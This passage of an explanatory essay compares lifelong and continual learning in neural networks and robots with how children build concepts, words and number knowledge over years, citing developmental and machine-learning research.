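# Lifelong learning in machines compared with the slow growth of human concepts and symbols

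## What lifelong learning means

Lifelong learning is learning that continues throughout a system's working life and that keeps and reuses what the system learned earlier. People do this without trying. A child builds up concepts and words over years of perceiving, handling things and talking with others, and she keeps adding to them as an adult, mostly without losing what she had. With machines, a developer usually trains a system for a limited time, then stops the training and puts the system to use without further learning. Researchers in robotics and machine learning have long wanted systems that carry on learning, an aim they variously call lifelong, continual, online, open-ended or developmental learning. Authors disagree on how these terms differ, but the differences matter when comparing a machine with a child, because a machine can fit one description and fail another.

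### How a neural network learns

Most current learning systems are neural networks, which consist of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random. The units take an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and compute an output, such as the probabilities of "cat" and "dog". The output depends on the weights, so the network stores what it has learned in them.

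Training needs a measure of error. A loss function turns the gap between the actual output and the desired one into a single number, high when the network is badly wrong and close to zero when it is right. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step downhill:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

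Here θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss and η for the step size. The procedure then repeats with fresh examples, often millions of times. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, give the minimal example of a network with 32 units, one input and one output. It has 64 adjustable numbers, so training is a search through a space of 64 dimensions. If the designer shrinks η to zero over time, the search ends at one setting of the weights and learning stops; otherwise, the network never settles.

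Each training step uses only a small batch of examples and lowers the loss on that batch, even if it raises the loss on other examples. Developers therefore shuffle the training data, so that each batch is a random sample of the whole set and its gradient matches, on average, the gradient for the whole set. If the network sees all the cats first and all the dogs afterwards, the later batches do nothing to preserve the weights that recognise cats, and the result can be catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of the earlier learning. Children don't get their experience in shuffled order. Parisi, Kemker and colleagues (2018), in *Continual Lifelong Learning with Neural Networks*, count this among the main gaps between laboratory networks and animals.

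When training ends, developers freeze the network's weights, test it on examples they held back, and deploy it. Behdin and colleagues call this cycle "train-then-fix". AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, followed it, and so do today's chatbots. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out. One advantage of this cycle is that a test result continues to describe the network for as long as the weights don't change.

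### Five overlapping terms

In robotics, the idea of lifelong learning goes back to *Lifelong Robot Learning*, in which Thrun and Mitchell (1995) argued that a robot facing many tasks over its lifetime could carry knowledge from one to the next and so need less practice in the real world. In *A Lifelong Learning Perspective for Mobile Robot Control*, Thrun (1994) described a robot that learned to drive to a marked object in under ten minutes, helped by networks he had trained beforehand to predict the effects of its actions and then frozen. Lifelong learning, unlike the neighbouring terms, requires both that the learner keep learning for as long as it works and that what it learned early be useful later.

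Continual learning is learning from data whose distribution changes over time, with limited or no access to the earlier data. An experimenter can set up these conditions in an afternoon with ten small tasks in a row, so a system can be a continual learner without ever being put to use. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) instead calls a problem in reinforcement learning (learning by trial from rewards) continual if the best agents never stop learning. The paper illustrates this with an environment that switches at random among ten hidden tasks, where a learner with a constant step size earned more reward than one whose step size shrank to zero.

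Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, object that if the same situations keep coming back, a learner with a good memory could master them all and then stop learning, so it would need to learn forever only if it kept forgetting. Abel and colleagues could answer that, in their formalism, an agent that keeps switching among a fixed set of policies (rules for choosing actions) still counts as learning. But this is a very weak sense of learning, and it leaves out retention, which matters most in the comparison with children. The narrower definition, based on changing data and restricted access, avoids the dispute.

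In online learning, the learner predicts, receives feedback and updates before moving to the next item, as a spam filter might after every message. Continual learning doesn't have to follow this sequence. *LibContinual* (2025), a software library for continual learning experiments, supports both an offline version, in which the learner gets the whole dataset for the current task at once, and an online version, in which the data stream past only once. Online learning doesn't require the learner to retain earlier knowledge, and *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes online learners as often struggling to do so.

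A machine can learn online even if its experience is interrupted. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski et al., 2026) separates three conditions, none of which implies the others: the learner updates as it goes, nobody tells it where one task ends and the next begins, and nobody resets the world between tasks. For example, a robot arm can update after every grasp while an experimenter resets the table each time and announces each new object. The arm learns online, but under much easier conditions than a young child at play.

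Open-ended learning adds novelty without limit. Sigaud and colleagues define a process as open-ended for an observer if, at any moment, it will later produce something that observer considers new. Such a process must produce infinitely many distinct things, whereas a continual learner with a finite list of tasks need not. The definition includes some dull cases, such as an agent whose goals are to count to ever higher numbers. Sigaud and colleagues accept this, and suggest either using a more demanding observer or requiring that entirely new kinds of goal appear. They also treat not forgetting as a separate property, so an open-ended learner could in principle lose each skill as it gained the next.

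In developmental learning, abilities emerge in stages from the system's own activity and its contact with others, and later abilities build on earlier ones. Nguyen (2024), in *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks*, traces the programme to Alan Turing's suggestion in 1950 that one might simulate a child's mind and then educate it. In *DREAM Architecture* (2020), a design for robots, each stage is necessary for the next, although an earlier stage may restart after a later one has begun. A language model that developers updated every month with new text, and that forgot nothing, would be a continual learner and arguably a lifelong one, but not a developmental one, because others chose its data and the updates could have come in any order. Robots have met the full description only in part. *Physical AI* (2026), a book-length survey, finds that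 studies typically demonstrate self-directed exploration, retention and social teaching separately, and over short periods.

### Stability and plasticity

Any system that keeps learning needs both stability, the capacity to keep old learning, and plasticity, the capacity to take in new learning. These conflict in a neural network because old and new learning share the same weights, so a step that improves the response to today's example may worsen the response to last month's. Brains face the same problem and seem to manage it well. Parisi and colleagues describe plasticity as highest in critical periods of early life and lower with age, yet adults still learn new motor skills without disrupting the ones they have.

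A system can easily retain old knowledge or learn new things if it doesn't have to do both. A network with a step size of zero, for example, is perfectly stable but will never learn anything again. Meinert and colleagues warn that an agent can look stable for this reason, or because it retrains on all past experience every time or uses a separate model for each task. The last two methods work, but their storage or computation grows without end. A claim that a system has solved the conflict between retention and new learning therefore means little unless that system is shown to do both within a stated budget.

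### The classical problem and its three assumptions

Researchers usually study this conflict in a standard form, which Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, set out as follows. Tasks arrive in a sequence T₁, T₂, …, T_K, each with its own data distribution D_k and its own loss L_k. At step k the learner can draw examples from D_k, while the data from earlier tasks are gone or available only in a restricted form. It should nevertheless keep the expected loss low on everything so far:

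minimise L₁(θ) + L₂(θ) + … + L_k(θ), with examples from D_k only

If the learner had the data from every task, this would be ordinary training. Without the earlier data, it can measure only the last term of the sum, so it cannot compute the gradient it needs. Suppose a network learns to tell the handwritten digits 0 and 1 apart, and then 2 and 3. During the second task it has no examples of 0 or 1 with which to check whether the latest update has made it worse at the first task.

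Hou and colleagues find three assumptions in this setting that researchers seldom stated. The first is that learning happens in a dedicated training stage before deployment. The second is that the weights hold what the system has learned. The third is that gradients drive the changes, and that they are computed from data somebody supplied or collected in advance. These assumptions reflect the setting in which the field developed, and the goal of continual learning doesn't require them. The first doesn't hold for a child, who has no deployment date. Part of the third doesn't hold either, since she gathers much of her own data by reaching for things, dropping them and asking questions.

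### Three hard cases

Behdin and colleagues say that most providers of large language models replace their model with a retrained version every few months. Each version is frozen and learns nothing from its users, but the product keeps getting better informed. They concede that periodic retraining is a legitimate learning rule, but object that people outside the system usually decide when it runs and on what data. Whether this is lifelong learning depends on what one counts as the system. The individual model is not a lifelong learner, though the firm and its succession of models may be one if later versions build on earlier ones. Retraining from random weights on all the old and new data is not even continual learning, since the earlier data remain fully available.

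How often a system is updated does not by itself determine whether it is a lifelong learner. Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers, learns from which suggestions they accept. Each cycle of deployment, data collection and update takes between one and a half and two hours, and at that pace it becomes hard to tell retraining from online learning.

Next, a frozen model that keeps notes in files. Transformer ties learning to the updating of weights, and on that view the model learns nothing: it only looks things up. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents, uses a wider formula,

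(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

in which experience e changes the weights θ, the stored state s outside them, or both. A frozen model with a notebook is the case where θ stays the same and s changes. The mathematics of Abel and colleagues does not decide between the two views. Whether an agent counts as a continual learner depends, in their account, on a prior choice of "basis", the set of fixed behaviours among which the agent moves. If each state of the notebook makes a different behaviour, the agent moves with every entry. If the model and its note-taking routine together make one behaviour, it never moves at all.

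The wider view fits the definition of lifelong learning better, because the definition covers the whole system and does not specify where in it the learning must happen. Hou and colleagues use persistence to distinguish learning after deployment from mere computation, meaning that something from the earlier episode must remain and affect later behaviour. This is a sensible test, and notes can pass it only if the model reads and acts on them. Even then, notes are not equivalent to changed weights, because the network that interprets them stays the same and gets no better at reading them.

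The last case is a person who can form no new long-term memories. Transformer compares the frozen chatbot to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who tattoos clues on his body because he cannot remember them. In the strict version of the condition assumed here, no new fact, habit or motor skill lasts. Such a person's stability is intact, because they still have the concepts and language they learned earlier. They can also follow an argument or adjust to a stranger's accent within a conversation. But they have no lasting plasticity, so none of that adjustment counts as lifelong learning by the test of persistence.

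If we count Leonard's tattoos as part of the system, then to be consistent we should say that he and his notes together keep learning in a limited way, as the model with files does. Many people will reasonably resist this, because a concept, in the sense that matters for children, is a lasting internal representation that lets its owner infer things about objects she has never encountered. Leonard can read that a certain man is lying to him, but he cannot become a better judge of liars over the years.

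## How children form concepts and symbols over years

Developmental psychologists have worked out when children reach many of the steps in forming concepts and learning to use symbols. They agree far less on how much of these abilities is present at birth, how much comes from the child's own experience, and how much from language and other people.

### From two months to twenty years

Babies sort what they see long before they talk. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of awake infants while pictures from twelve categories, including cats, trees and shopping carts, loomed towards them. They obtained usable scans from 101 two-month-olds and 44 nine-month-olds. In the ventral visual cortex, which adults use to recognise things, pictures from the same category produced similar patterns of activity,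 even after the researchers accounted for size, shape and colour. The division between animate and inanimate things was present but faint. Its correlation with brain patterns (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults.

Estimates of when infants first understand a word depend on the method. Using parents' reports, Segbers and Schroeder, in *How many words do children know?*, put the first understood word at eight to ten months, with more than 150 words understood by sixteen months. Eye-tracking gives earlier ages. In an experiment described in *Word knowledge in six- to nine-month-old Norwegian infants?*, six-month-olds who heard "mummy" looked longer at a video of their mother than at one of their father. But results for ordinary nouns are fragile. In *No Evidence of Robust Noun-Referent Associations*, Steil, Friedrich and Schild (2021) tested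 42 infants from German-speaking homes, aged between six and fourteen months. The infants saw pairs of pictures while a stranger named one picture in each pair, and they did not look at the named picture more than at the other.

Children's ability to recognise words may develop gradually rather than appear at a single age. Frank, Marchman and colleagues pooled eye-tracking data from 2,555 English-speaking children aged six months to six years (*Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*). Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of age, so it improved by a similar amount each time age doubled. Recognition also became faster and more consistent, as performance does when people practise a skill.

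Children say their first words at around twelve months, though one of the two example children in I-LABS's *Vocabulary Growth* has said none by fourteen months. Segbers and Schroeder cite averages of about 50 spoken words at eighteen months and 200 at two years. Vocabulary size varies widely between children of the same age. Among the 442 eighteen-month-olds in *Neighbourhood Density and Word Production*, it ranged from zero to 517 words, with a median of 84.

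Estimates for older children depend on what counts as a word. Segbers and Schroeder count lemmas (base forms, so that "walk" and "walked" are one word) and estimate that German first-graders know 5,900, while an earlier American estimate for the same grade is about 10,000. *How Many Words Do We Know?* (Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues, 2016) estimates that a twenty-year-old American knows 42,000 lemmas, with 27,000 for the lowest 5 per cent of people and 52,000 for the highest 5 per cent. Going from 10,000 to 42,000 in fourteen years means learning about six new words a day. Some of this knowledge is very shallow, since Brysbaert and colleagues count a word as known even if the person knows only that it exists.

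Children can use number words long before they know what the words mean. In *Children's Acquisition of the Number Words and the Counting System* (1992), Wynn followed two- and three-year-olds, asking them to hand over a certain number of toys. Many could recite the numbers to five or beyond, yet gave a random handful when asked for two. Typically a child of about two and a half can give one toy correctly, and some months later two, then three. At around three and a half or four, she grasps that the last word of a count is the number of things counted, and from then on she can give any number she can count to. Piantadosi, Jara-Ettinger and Gibson (2014), in *Children's Learning of Number Words in an Indigenous Farming-Foraging Group*, found that Tsimane' children in Bolivia learn number words in the same order, but are years older when they do.

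### The experience behind the milestones

We can roughly estimate how long a child has been awake from how much children typically sleep. If a baby sleeps about 14.5 hours a day in her first year, 13 in her second and 11.5 from then until she turns six, she has been awake for about 7,500 hours by her second birthday and 26,000 by her sixth.

The number of words she hears is less certain. Hart and Risley (1995), in *Meaningful Differences in the Everyday Experience of Young American Children*, recorded 42 families for an hour a month. By extrapolating from these recordings, they estimated that a child has between 3 and 11 million words a year spoken to her, depending on the family. The sample was small, and the figures leave out speech she overhears. Brysbaert and colleagues estimate 11.7 million words a year. They used recordings of students, who spoke about 16,000 words a day, and doubled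 the figure to include what the students heard. This estimate is for adults, so it is better treated as an upper limit for a small child.

| Age | Milestone | Waking hours so far | Words heard so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Visual cortex separates some categories | 600 | 0.5–2 million |
| 6–10 months | First understood words | 1,700–2,900 | 1.5–10 million |
| 12 months | First spoken word | 3,500 | 3–12 million |
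| 2 years | About 200 spoken words | 7,500 | 6–23 million |
| 3½–4 years | Grasp of counting | 14,000–17,000 | 11–47 million |
| 6 years | 6,000–10,000 known words | 26,000 | 18–70 million |
| 20 years | About 42,000 known words | 100,000 | about 230 million, without reading |

She is also moving for much of this time. In *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012) watched 12- to 19-month-old infants during free play and counted an average of 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. At that rate, six hours of play a day would come to about 14,000 steps, or about five million a year.

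### Category, concept and symbol

Even if a two-month-old's visual cortex groups cats together, she may not know what a cat is. In scans by O'Doherty and colleagues, the visual cortex grouped a rubber duck with animals at every age, including in adults. The adults knew that a rubber duck isn't alive, so the grouping must reflect less than what they knew.

Taniguchi, Ugur and colleagues (2018), in *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems*, use board games to distinguish categories from concepts. AlphaGo plays Go superbly, but its strategy lies in its weights and it cannot extract or explain that strategy, so in their view it has no concept of Go. They then imagine an agent that can explain its strategies for Go, chess, checkers and Monopoly. By clustering these strategies, the agent could tell the games apart and also group them together. It would then have the category of board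 games, meaning a grouping of things it treats as alike. To have the concept, it would also need to work out what is essential to board games, for instance that play takes place on a flat surface divided into segments, even if the clustering had not used this fact. It would also need to connect the result with language, so that it could recognise a board game from a description.

Taniguchi and colleagues add that nobody else could extract AlphaGo's strategy either, but this claim is now dated. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a successor program, and taught them to grandmasters. The example still holds in a weaker form, because people did the extracting. The requirement that a concept be linked with language is a more serious problem. Read strictly, it would mean that infants who cannot yet talk have no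 concepts, although Taniguchi and colleagues themselves cite the psychologist Jean Mandler's evidence for concepts before speech. It seems better to treat the link with words as something a concept makes possible. An infant first needs a lasting representation from which she can infer what she hasn't seen, for instance that a cup that looks like paper will feel soft.

Taniguchi and colleagues follow the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in defining a symbol by three parts: a sign (the sound "apple"), an object (apples), and an interpretant, which is the sign's effect on someone who perceives it and so connects it to the object. The sign's meaning can change with the listener and the occasion. Between nine and thirteen months, infants begin to make deliberate signals, such as pointing at a toy and checking an adult's face. Elizabeth Bates, who studied these signals, would not call them symbols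 until the child understands that the sign can stand for the thing but is different from it.

By fifteen months, infants can learn something about a new word's meaning without seeing the object it names. In *Semantic priming supports infants' ability to learn names of unseen objects*, Luchkina and Waxman (2025) showed infants several members of a family, such as fruits, and let them hear the names, then called a hidden object "a modi". They later showed the infants two unfamiliar objects and asked for the modi. The fifteen-month-olds favoured the object from the same family, while the twelve-month-olds did not.

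### Concepts built from experience

On the bottom-up account, children build concepts from their own sensory and motor experience, without ready-made categories. Jean Piaget gave this account its classic form, dividing the first two years, the sensorimotor period, into six stages. The newborn has reflexes such as sucking. Over the next months she repeats actions that happen to please her, first on her own body and then on objects, like kicking to shake a mobile. Towards the end of the first year she combines actions to reach a goal, and in the fifth stage, from about twelve months, she experiments to find new means. She first begins to work things out in her head in the sixth stage, at around eighteen months, and Piaget thought symbols grew out of this. Later researchers found several of these abilities at younger ages than he did. Taniguchi and colleagues cite evidence that infants can pull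 a towel to bring a distant toy within reach by twelve months.

Lawrence Barsalou's theory of perceptual symbols holds that the brain stores parts of perceptual experience and partly re-enacts them when a person thinks. Many cognitive scientists had instead treated a concept as an abstract token, like a word in a dictionary, with no trace of the senses through which the person acquired it. (Barsalou's "perceptual symbols" fall under concepts in the sense used here, because they are internal and not shared.) The theory explains how people can make up a category on the spot, such as things to take on a camping trip, by imagining the trip. A fixed store of tokens does not readily explain this ability. Taniguchi and colleagues favour the theory but concede that it has been hard to test as a whole.

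Smith and Gasser (2005) suggest that because the senses overlap in time, what a baby learns through one can help her learn through the others. A baby who turns a cup in her hands, for example, sees its shape change as she feels it move. *The Development of Embodied Cognition* also describes an experiment with transparent boxes. Nine-month-olds usually reach straight for a toy inside one and hit the wall, even though the box has an opening. Babies who had been playing with transparent containers at home found the opening quickly, without having been taught anything about transparency, but babies who had played with opaque ones did not.

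Early vocabulary partly fits this account. According to *Its All in the Interaction* (2024), the words children learn first are both frequent and easy to picture, and neither property is enough alone. "The", for example, is very frequent but has no visible referent. However, *Consistency in Early Vocabulary*, a comparison of fifteen languages, finds "hi", "bye" and "peekaboo" among the usual first ten words, along with "mommy", "daddy" and "woof woof". Greetings have no visible referent either. Children learn them because they are useful for interacting with other people, so a theory of early words must account for social interaction as well as seeing objects.

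### Core knowledge and conceptual change

Elizabeth Spelke has long argued that children's learning builds on innate knowledge. Spelke and Kinzler (2007), in *Core Knowledge*, propose that infants inherit separate systems for representing objects, actions, number and space, and perhaps a fifth for social partners. Each system has its own limits, which also appear in adults and many animals. The best evidence comes from babies with almost no experience. Izard, Sann and colleagues (2009), in *Newborn Infants Perceive Abstract Numbers*, played sequences of syllables to infants about two days old and showed them pictures with different numbers of shapes. Infants who had heard groups of four syllables looked longer at four shapes than at twelve, and those who had heard groups of twelve looked longer at twelve. They are unlikely to have learned to match number across hearing and sight in two days.

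At least some of what infants know about objects develops after birth, through maturation, learning or both. In *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy* (1983), Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving behind a block, with only its two ends in view, and the infants responded as if it were one rod. Slater, Morison and colleagues repeated this with newborns in *Newborn and Older Infants' Perception of Partly Occluded Objects* (1990), and the newborns responded as if they saw two pieces.

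The brain scans at two months don't settle whether categories are inborn or learned either. Infants that age have already had some visual experience, though only about six hundred waking hours of it, with blurry eyesight. O'Doherty and colleagues compared the infants' brain patterns with the activity of an artificial neural network that looked at the same pictures. The match was better when the network had been trained on images, even without labels, than when its weights were random. Visual experience could therefore supply the categories, but the comparison cannot show that it did in these infants. They also found that a region on the side of the brain, which in adults responds to whole objects, had hardly begun to distinguish the pictures at two months. This counts against theories in which the visual system matures in strict order from simple features to complex ones. Such theories are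 also called "bottom-up", but they concern the order in which brain areas mature, and a child might still build her concepts from experience even if they are wrong. O'Doherty and colleagues suspect a mixture of inborn responsiveness and rapid learning.

Susan Carey accepts core knowledge but denies that later concepts are just more of it. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) she argues that children sometimes acquire concepts they could not have expressed in terms of their earlier ones, and number is her main example. Infants have two ways of representing quantity. One tracks up to three individual things exactly and the other represents large quantities only roughly, so neither can represent exactly seven. The limit of three shows up in *The Representations Underlying Infants' Choice of More* (2002), where Feigenson, Carey and Hauser let infants of ten and twelve months watch crackers go into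 two buckets. The infants crawled to the bucket with three rather than two, but chose at random between three and four, and even between two and four.

In Carey's account, children first learn the list of number words by heart, like a nursery rhyme. They then attach "one", "two" and "three" to the small sets they can track. Eventually they notice that moving one word along the list goes with adding one thing to the set, and they extend this to the whole list. If children had to construct this idea, we would expect the slow progress seen in Wynn's task.

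Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the Boot to the Bootstrap*, object to the last step. A child can't tell from the first three or four number words that the numbers go on for ever; they might start again after ten, as the hours do after twelve. A child who draws the right conclusion must already have had some idea of what numbers are like. This is a strong objection to the claim that the list alone yields the concept of number. It is a weaker objection to Carey's more modest claim that learning the list changes what a child can think, because even a child who already has some idea of numbers needs a way to represent exactly seven, and the number words provide one.

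### Other people, and why a symbol system needs both

Michael Tomasello's account starts from communication. He says that up to about nine months, an infant deals with either a person or a thing. Between nine and twelve months, she begins to attend to a thing together with somebody else and to treat that person as having goals. This lets her consider what a speaker means by a word. *Infants' Contribution to the Achievement of Joint Reference* (Baldwin, 1991) shows why this matters. In the experiment, an adult looked at a toy and named it while infants of sixteen to nineteen months were looking at a different one. Simply linking the sound to what they saw would have led the infants to attach the name to the wrong toy. They did not do this, and the older ones learned which toy the name referred to.

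Speech may affect categories even earlier. *Can you see what I am talking about?* cites experiments in which infants of three to four months formed a category more easily when each member was paired with a spoken label than with tones. This benefit is not specific to words at first. In *Nonhuman Primate Vocalizations Support Categorization in Very Young Human Infants*, Ferry, Hespos and Waxman (2013) found that lemur calls also helped at that age, but no longer did by six months.

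A symbol system needs both individual learning and social convention. A child learning alone could use any sound for dogs, and could group dogs with wolves or with everything that has four legs. To be understood, she has to match both her signs and her groupings to those of her community. Parents help by guessing what she means and correcting her. Convention alone is not enough either, because a dictionary defines words by other words, and someone who understood none of them could look words up forever without learning what any of them meant. Each learner must herself connect some words with what she has seen and done. She can then learn others from descriptions.

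Taniguchi and colleagues describe a loop in which people's separate efforts to communicate produce a shared system of symbols, which then constrains what each person can usefully say. Because no central authority fixed the system, it keeps changing, though it looks stable over a short time or in a large community.

Some deaf adults in Nicaragua never learned a sign language and invented gestures of their own, though they grew up among people who count and use money. In *Number Without a Language Model*, Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011) found that these adults held up fingers to communicate about number, but were often off by one or two for numbers above three. They had plenty of experience with sets of things, but without a counting routine learned from others, that experience had not given them exact large numbers.

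### What children forget

Human learning accumulates unevenly. Adults remember almost nothing from their first few years, a gap called infantile amnesia. *Hippocampal encoding of memories in human infants* (2025) reports evidence that infants can store memories of single events, contrary to one explanation of the gap. Researchers scanned awake infants as they looked at new photographs, then tested whether their gaze showed that they recognised the photographs. From about one year of age, greater activity in the hippocampus, a brain region adults need for remembering events, went with later recognition. The loss therefore probably happens after the memories are stored.

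Work on rodents, which also have infantile amnesia, suggests how it happens. According to *Retrosplenial cortex maturation aligns with the transition from infant forgetting*, strong reminders, or direct stimulation of the cells that were active during learning, can bring a lost infant memory back, so the brain had not erased it. In humans, memories begin to last from about age five. *Long‐Term Memory Engrams From Development to Adulthood* points to the rapid growth of new cells in the young hippocampus, which compete with existing ones, as a possible cause of the forgetting. Slowing this growth made infant mice remember for longer, and increasing it made adult mice recall less. If the same holds for people, some of young children's plasticity makes their memories less stable. Children mainly lose memories of events, which depend on a different brain system from words and skills, and they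 keep concepts such as what a cake is.

Children can also lose a language if they stop hearing it. In *Brain Imaging of Language Plasticity in Adopted Adults*, Pallier, Dehaene and colleagues (2003) tested people born in Korea whom French families had adopted between the ages of three and eight. Some of them must once have spoken Korean fluently, but as adults the adoptees could not distinguish Korean sentences from sentences in other foreign languages, and their brains responded no more to Korean than to languages they had never heard.

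Children who stop using their first language may not lose it completely. In *Mapping the Unconscious Maintenance of a Lost First Language* (2014), Pierce, Klein and colleagues scanned girls aged nine to seventeen who had left China for French-speaking homes at about age one and remembered no Chinese. When they heard Chinese tones, their brain activity resembled that of girls who still spoke Chinese and differed from that of girls who had only ever known French. These children had gone years without any practice, which is a much harsher test of retention than learning something new. A child who learns French while her family goes on speaking Korean to her usually keeps both languages.

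Some kinds of learning have sensitive periods, meaning that the same experience can have a lasting effect at one age and little effect at another. In *Cross-Language Speech Perception*, Werker and Tees (1984) found that English-learning infants of six to eight months could hear differences between Hindi consonants that English doesn't use, and that most had lost this ability by ten to twelve months. In *Early Visual Experience and Face Processing*, Le Grand, Mondloch and colleagues (2001) tested people born with cataracts that had blocked patterned vision until surgery at two to six months of age. At least nine years after surgery, they were still worse than others at telling apart faces that differed only in the spacing of the features.

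In *A Critical Period for Second Language Acquisition*, Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018) analysed an online grammar test taken by two-thirds of a million people. They estimated that the ability to learn grammar declines sharply only at around seventeen, although other researchers dispute that the drop is so sudden. Vocabulary learning seems to have no such limit. Brysbaert and colleagues estimate that people learn another 6,000 words between the ages of twenty and sixty.

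## Robots that form concepts from their own experience

Since the early 2000s, a few groups of roboticists have built machines meant to form concepts by handling objects and listening to people. These robots have typically learned fewer than a hundred words, over days or weeks. They are still useful to compare with children because their designers had to specify every step, including those that a child's body and brain take care of.

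### From sight, sound and touch to a category

Multimodal latent Dirichlet allocation has been tested in the longest experiments. It grew out of a technique for finding topics in documents, which ignores word order and groups words that tend to occur together. "Goal", "referee" and "penalty" end up in one topic without anyone labelling a document as being about sport. The multimodal version treats each object as a document and what the robot senses as the words.

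*Online Object Categorization Using Multimodal Information Autonomously Acquired by a Mobile Robot*, by Araki, Nakamura and colleagues, describes a robot that collects this information itself. The robot picks up an unfamiliar object, puts it on a small table held in its other hand, and takes 36 pictures from different sides. It closes its fingers on the object five times while 162 pressure sensors record the contact. Then it shakes the object and records the sound. Software compares small patches of the pictures with 500 standard patterns and counts how often each pattern occurs. It does the same with 50 patterns for sound and 15 for touch. If a person describes the object, the software also counts the words in the description.

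The model assumes that hidden categories produced all four sets. Nakamura, Nagai and Taniguchi (2017), in *SERKET*, set out the assumed process, which in slightly different notation runs as follows for an object j:

1. Choose the object's mix of categories: μⱼ ~ Dirichlet(α)
2. For each feature of each sense m, choose a category from that mix: z ~ μⱼ
3. Choose the feature from that category's list for that sense: w ~ φ(m, z)

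A Dirichlet distribution generates sets of proportions that add up to one, and α controls how even they tend to be. The list φ(m, k) gives the probability of each pattern of sense m in category k, such as how often bottles produce each of the 15 touch patterns. The model uses the same mix of categories for sight, sound, touch and words, so information from one sense is evidence about the others.

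Nobody tells the robot which category an object belongs to, so the software has to work backwards from the counts. It uses Gibbs sampling, which starts by giving every feature a random category and then goes through the features again and again, choosing a new category for each with probability

P(z = k) ∝ (n₁ + α) × (n₂ + β) / (n₃ + Wβ)

Here n₁ is the number of the object's other features now in category k, n₂ is how often this feature occurs in k across all objects, n₃ is the total number of features of that sense in k, W is the number of possible patterns for the sense, and β is a small constant. Suppose seven of the object's other features are in category A and two are in B. The feature being assigned, a yielding touch, makes up 40 per cent of A's touch features and 5 per cent of B's. Ignoring the constants, the products are 7 × 0.40 = 2.8 and 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, so the feature goes to A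 with a probability of about 97 per cent. Over many rounds, features that occur together settle into the same category.

The robot can then predict what it hasn't sensed. To guess a word from sight, it weighs each category's words by how well the category fits what it sees:

P(word | sight) = Σₖ P(word | k) × P(k | sight)

For a small example, take two equally common categories with these made-up probabilities, and assume that each object belongs wholly to one of them.

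| Feature | Soft toys | Plastic bottles |
|---|---|---|
| Furry patch (sight) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Shiny patch (sight) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Hard (touch) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| "Plushie" (word) | 0.7 | 0.05 |

The robot sees two furry patches and a shiny one. The probability of seeing these is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144 for a soft toy and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 for a bottle, so the probability that the object is a soft toy is 0.144/0.176, or 82 per cent. The probability of the word "plushie" is then 0.82 × 0.7 + 0.18 × 0.05, or about 58 per cent. The same method gives a 23 per cent chance that the object will feel hard. If the robot squeezes it and it does feel hard, the probability of a soft toy drops to 36 per cent and that of "plushie" to 28 per cent.

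This meets the definition of a concept in a thin sense, since the representation lasts, predicts unseen properties and connects with words. The robot's categories may still differ from human ones. Araki and colleagues asked nine people to sort 50 household objects, and the people agreed most when they used 11 groups, so the researchers gave the robot 11 categories and scored it against the most common human sorting. The robot placed about 70 per cent of the objects correctly after hearing descriptions of only five, and 90.8 per cent after hearing descriptions of 35. When it had heard few words, it tended to merge plastic bottles with shampoo, which sound similar when shaken, and yarn with soft toys, which feel similar. Taniguchi and colleagues remark that the categories a robot forms from its senses at first suit only that robot, and that words bring them closer to human ones.

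The robot could also suggest words for objects it had never handled, and at best 79.4 per cent of its suggestions were suitable. It did poorly with words like "red", which apply to objects in many categories but never to every object in a category.

Araki and colleagues wanted the robot to learn during everyday use, so they wrote a version that discards each object's data after learning from it. Before each new object, this version multiplies the stored counts by 1 − λ, where λ is a forgetting factor. With λ at 0.1, an object's counts shrink to about 35 per cent of their original size after ten more objects. When the robot heard words for 15 objects, its accuracy was 66.8 per cent with no forgetting and 73.0 per cent with λ at 0.1, though higher values made it worse. Forgetting probably helped because the earliest counts date from when the model had hardly learned anything, and they otherwise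 keep too much influence. Running many copies with different settings, and keeping those that best predicted the person's words, raised accuracy to 83.1 per cent. Training on all the data at once still gave the best final result.

Sight, sound and touch also don't show what objects are for. In *SERKET*, Nakamura and colleagues added recordings of people's movements as they used each object, such as pouring, throwing or drinking, and accuracy in sorting the objects rose from 72 to 94 per cent. Some of the remaining errors came from similarities in use, such as grouping shampoo with salad dressing because people pour both.

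### Lessons for a week, then for a month

The robot that sorted the 50 objects had a dictionary and software that split sentences into words, whereas an infant has to find the words in a stream of sound. The robot in Araki, Nakamura and Nagai's *Online Learning of Words by Robots* (2013) had no dictionary. It could recognise the individual sounds of Japanese, but had to work out where words began and ended by looking for recurring strings of sounds. One person taught it for three to five hours a day over a week, giving 200 lessons on 125 objects in 1,055 utterances. Even if each utterance had five words, the robot heard only about 5,000 words that week, fewer than the 8,000 or so that children hear in a day at the low end of Hart and Risley's estimates.

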